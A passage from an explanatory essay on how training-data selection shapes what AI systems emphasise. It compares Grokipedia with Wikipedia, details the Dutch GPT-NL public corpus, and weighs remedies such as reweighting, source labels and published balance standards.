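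Grokipedia's political shift was smaller than Musk's rhetoric might suggest. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 article pairs, describes earlier research that found both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans left could call the difference an improvement. Grokipedia's weaker sourcing is harder to defend, because an encyclopedia can move to the right without citing worse sources.

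Adair found the same mix of gains and losses in his own entry. Wikipedia's article about him was 700 words long and Grokipedia's was 5,600. The Grokipedia article contained 32 errors and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. A second article credited him with another man's baseball career. Yet he thought Grokipedia often added context that Wikipedia lacked, and that Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find it.

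Correcting Grokipedia's articles has also been a problem. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no visible changes to them after April 24, 2026, though Grokipedia had not announced a halt. By August, 13,002 suggestions from readers were waiting for a decision. Updates resumed in late September. Wikipedia publishes every edit and lets other people reverse it. On Grokipedia, a model decides what to write and when to revise it, so a reader who disagrees with the emphasis has little power to change it.

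### What a curated national corpus gains and loses

The Dutch government has paid for a different kind of selection. GPT-NL is a Dutch language model funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and its developers wanted to use only text they had permission to use. They describe the public part of its training data in van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. It contains about 36 billion Dutch tokens:

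| Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and provincial council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other national government, parliamentary and court documents | 9.0 | 25% |
| YouTube transcripts translated into Dutch | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old texts from the national library and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Web pages with verified open licences | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Other | 3.0 | 8% |

GPT-NL's developers know where its training text came from and can show that they had the right to use it. Other researchers can inspect the public part of the corpus, which is impossible with most commercial corpora. Van Oort and colleagues hope that choosing mostly "heavily curated and moderated content" will reduce harmful bias and offensive language, though they haven't measured whether a model trained on it is less biased. They also intend GPT-NL mainly to interpret verifiable information from databases,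 not to supply knowledge of its own, so gaps in its general knowledge are less damaging.

The losses follow from what institutions write down. Council documents mention damp housing when it reaches the agenda, and describe it in officials' language. A tenant who complains only to friends on a forum doesn't appear. The corpus leaves out Reddit and nearly all the ordinary web, partly because of offensive content and partly because of copyright. Strict licence checks reduced 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text to about 40 million. The archives bring in books and letters by other kinds of writers, but everything in them is at least 100 years old.

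The developers tried to add more varied voices through the YouTube transcripts, but those speakers were speaking English or Spanish, so much of the everyday speech in the Dutch corpus comes from people who weren't speaking Dutch. Curation also didn't remove all the offensive text. The developers kept the archives, which contain a lot of it, for their value as a record of Dutch culture.

Licensing can also change what a corpus emphasises, for reasons unrelated to quality. The developers excluded Wikipedia because they thought its licence might force them to release their model on the same terms. They replaced it with sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of separate facts (for example, that Willem-Alexander holds the title Prince of Orange). A list of facts has no opening paragraph and gives no fact more space than another, so it doesn't show which ones an encyclopedia article would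 emphasise. But the developers removed people who had no Wikipedia page, partly to protect privacy, so Wikipedia's judgement of who is notable still shaped the corpus.

The full training data includes about 25 billion more Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners. This text fills some of the gap in recent events and reintroduces the news judgement of the publishers who signed. Outsiders will see only a description of it. The developers also repeat some collections more than others, partly based on how risky they judge each one, so the shares in the table aren't the final mixture.

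The Netherlands and China both support curated corpora, but a selection does less damage where rival selections are legal, as they are in the Netherlands. Dutch developers can train on other text, and Dutch critics can publish what GPT-NL leaves out.

### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies act on different parts of the process:

| Remedy | What it changes | Who decides | What it can leave unchanged |
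|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting sources | Shares of the corpus | Developer | Skews that all the sources have in common |
| Labelling documents by origin | What a model can learn about each source | Developer | The amount of text on each topic |
| National or licensed corpora | Which texts a developer can use | Public bodies and publishers | Silence on what those institutions ignore |
| Published standards for balance | Finished answers | Developer, sometimes with large customers | Topics that the tests don't count |

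Reweighting has the best experimental support. Changing the mixture changes test scores, as Wettig and colleagues showed, and Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by adding invented documents. Neither study measured which topics models raise in open answers. Large corrections also run short of text. To raise a topic's share from q to t, a developer has to multiply the weight of its documents by

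t(1 − q) / [q(1 − t)]

In the earlier example, 3 percent of the articles about deaths concerned heart disease, which caused 30 percent of deaths. Raising the share of articles to 30 percent would require giving the heart disease articles a weight of 13.9, so the model would train on each of the 300 articles about 14 times. It would learn those stories very well, along with any slant they had. Commissioning new articles would avoid the repetition, but someone would have to decide what they should stress.

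Labels address a different problem, which Waight and colleagues describe in a warning quoted in Hendrix's *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026): a model "severs information and opinion from their source". In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao, Alexander Wettig and colleagues tested a simple kind of label by putting each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one while using a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt also made harmful output less likely. So a model can learn that text differs between sources, and a developer can use this to choose between them.

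This doesn't show that labels would correct a model's emphasis. Labels based on web addresses would also miss the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found on unrelated sites. Labelling that text would require comparing it with known scripts, as they did.

Licensed corpora have good evidence for a different benefit. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers improved a model's skills, but those tests didn't measure emphasis.

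Published standards are the easiest remedy, and they apply whatever the source of a skew. Outsiders can also test whether a developer keeps to them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests have this advantage, but they measure how a model treats a subject that the prompt supplies. A developer could add open questions, ask each one many times, and publish the mention rates beside the standard it claims to follow. This would show when a model departs from the developer's own standard, though not which standard is right. Instructions alone may not close such a gap, since GPT-5 followed requests for a left-leaning summary much more reliably than requests for a right-leaning one.

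### A few models and very many readers

If a newspaper has poor judgement, a story it rejects may still appear in a rival. If each outlet has a 30 percent chance of ignoring an important problem and ten outlets decide independently, the chance that all of them ignore it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. For three AI assistants with the same 30 percent chance, it is 2.7 percent if they decide independently, but 30 percent if they always make the same choice, which is no better than having one. Similarity between models therefore matters as much as their number.

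Models resemble one another. All eight that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested gave libertarian arguments more emphasis than their baseline, although they came from several companies in two countries. But the newspapers in the comparison aren't independent either. They print the same wire copy, and the three American outlets that Our World in Data studied had much the same skew towards violent deaths. So moving from newspapers to assistants loses less variety than the calculation suggests, at least in countries where newspapers already copied one another.

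Omissions are harder to notice in an assistant's answers than in a newspaper, however. A newspaper's readers all see the same front page, so a reader or a rival paper can point out what is missing. An assistant gives each user a different answer, so people can detect a regular omission only by comparing many answers.

The main counter-argument is that users, unlike readers of a printed newspaper, can change what they are given. They choose the questions, and they can ask an assistant for the other side or tell it to write from any viewpoint. There is good evidence that this works. Explicit requests usually overrode the default position in IssueBench, and personal details changed which issues chatbots stressed in Norway's election.

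But users can only ask for what they already know might be missing. Someone who has never heard of carbon pricing, for example, won't ask about it and will see the solutions the model offers first. Even asking for bolder ideas rarely brought up social and economic change in the tests by Peter and colleagues. People are also least likely to steer a model when they are new to a subject and ask open questions, which is when its default emphasis matters most. A follow-up such as "What have you left out?" still relies on the model's own judgement of what is important.
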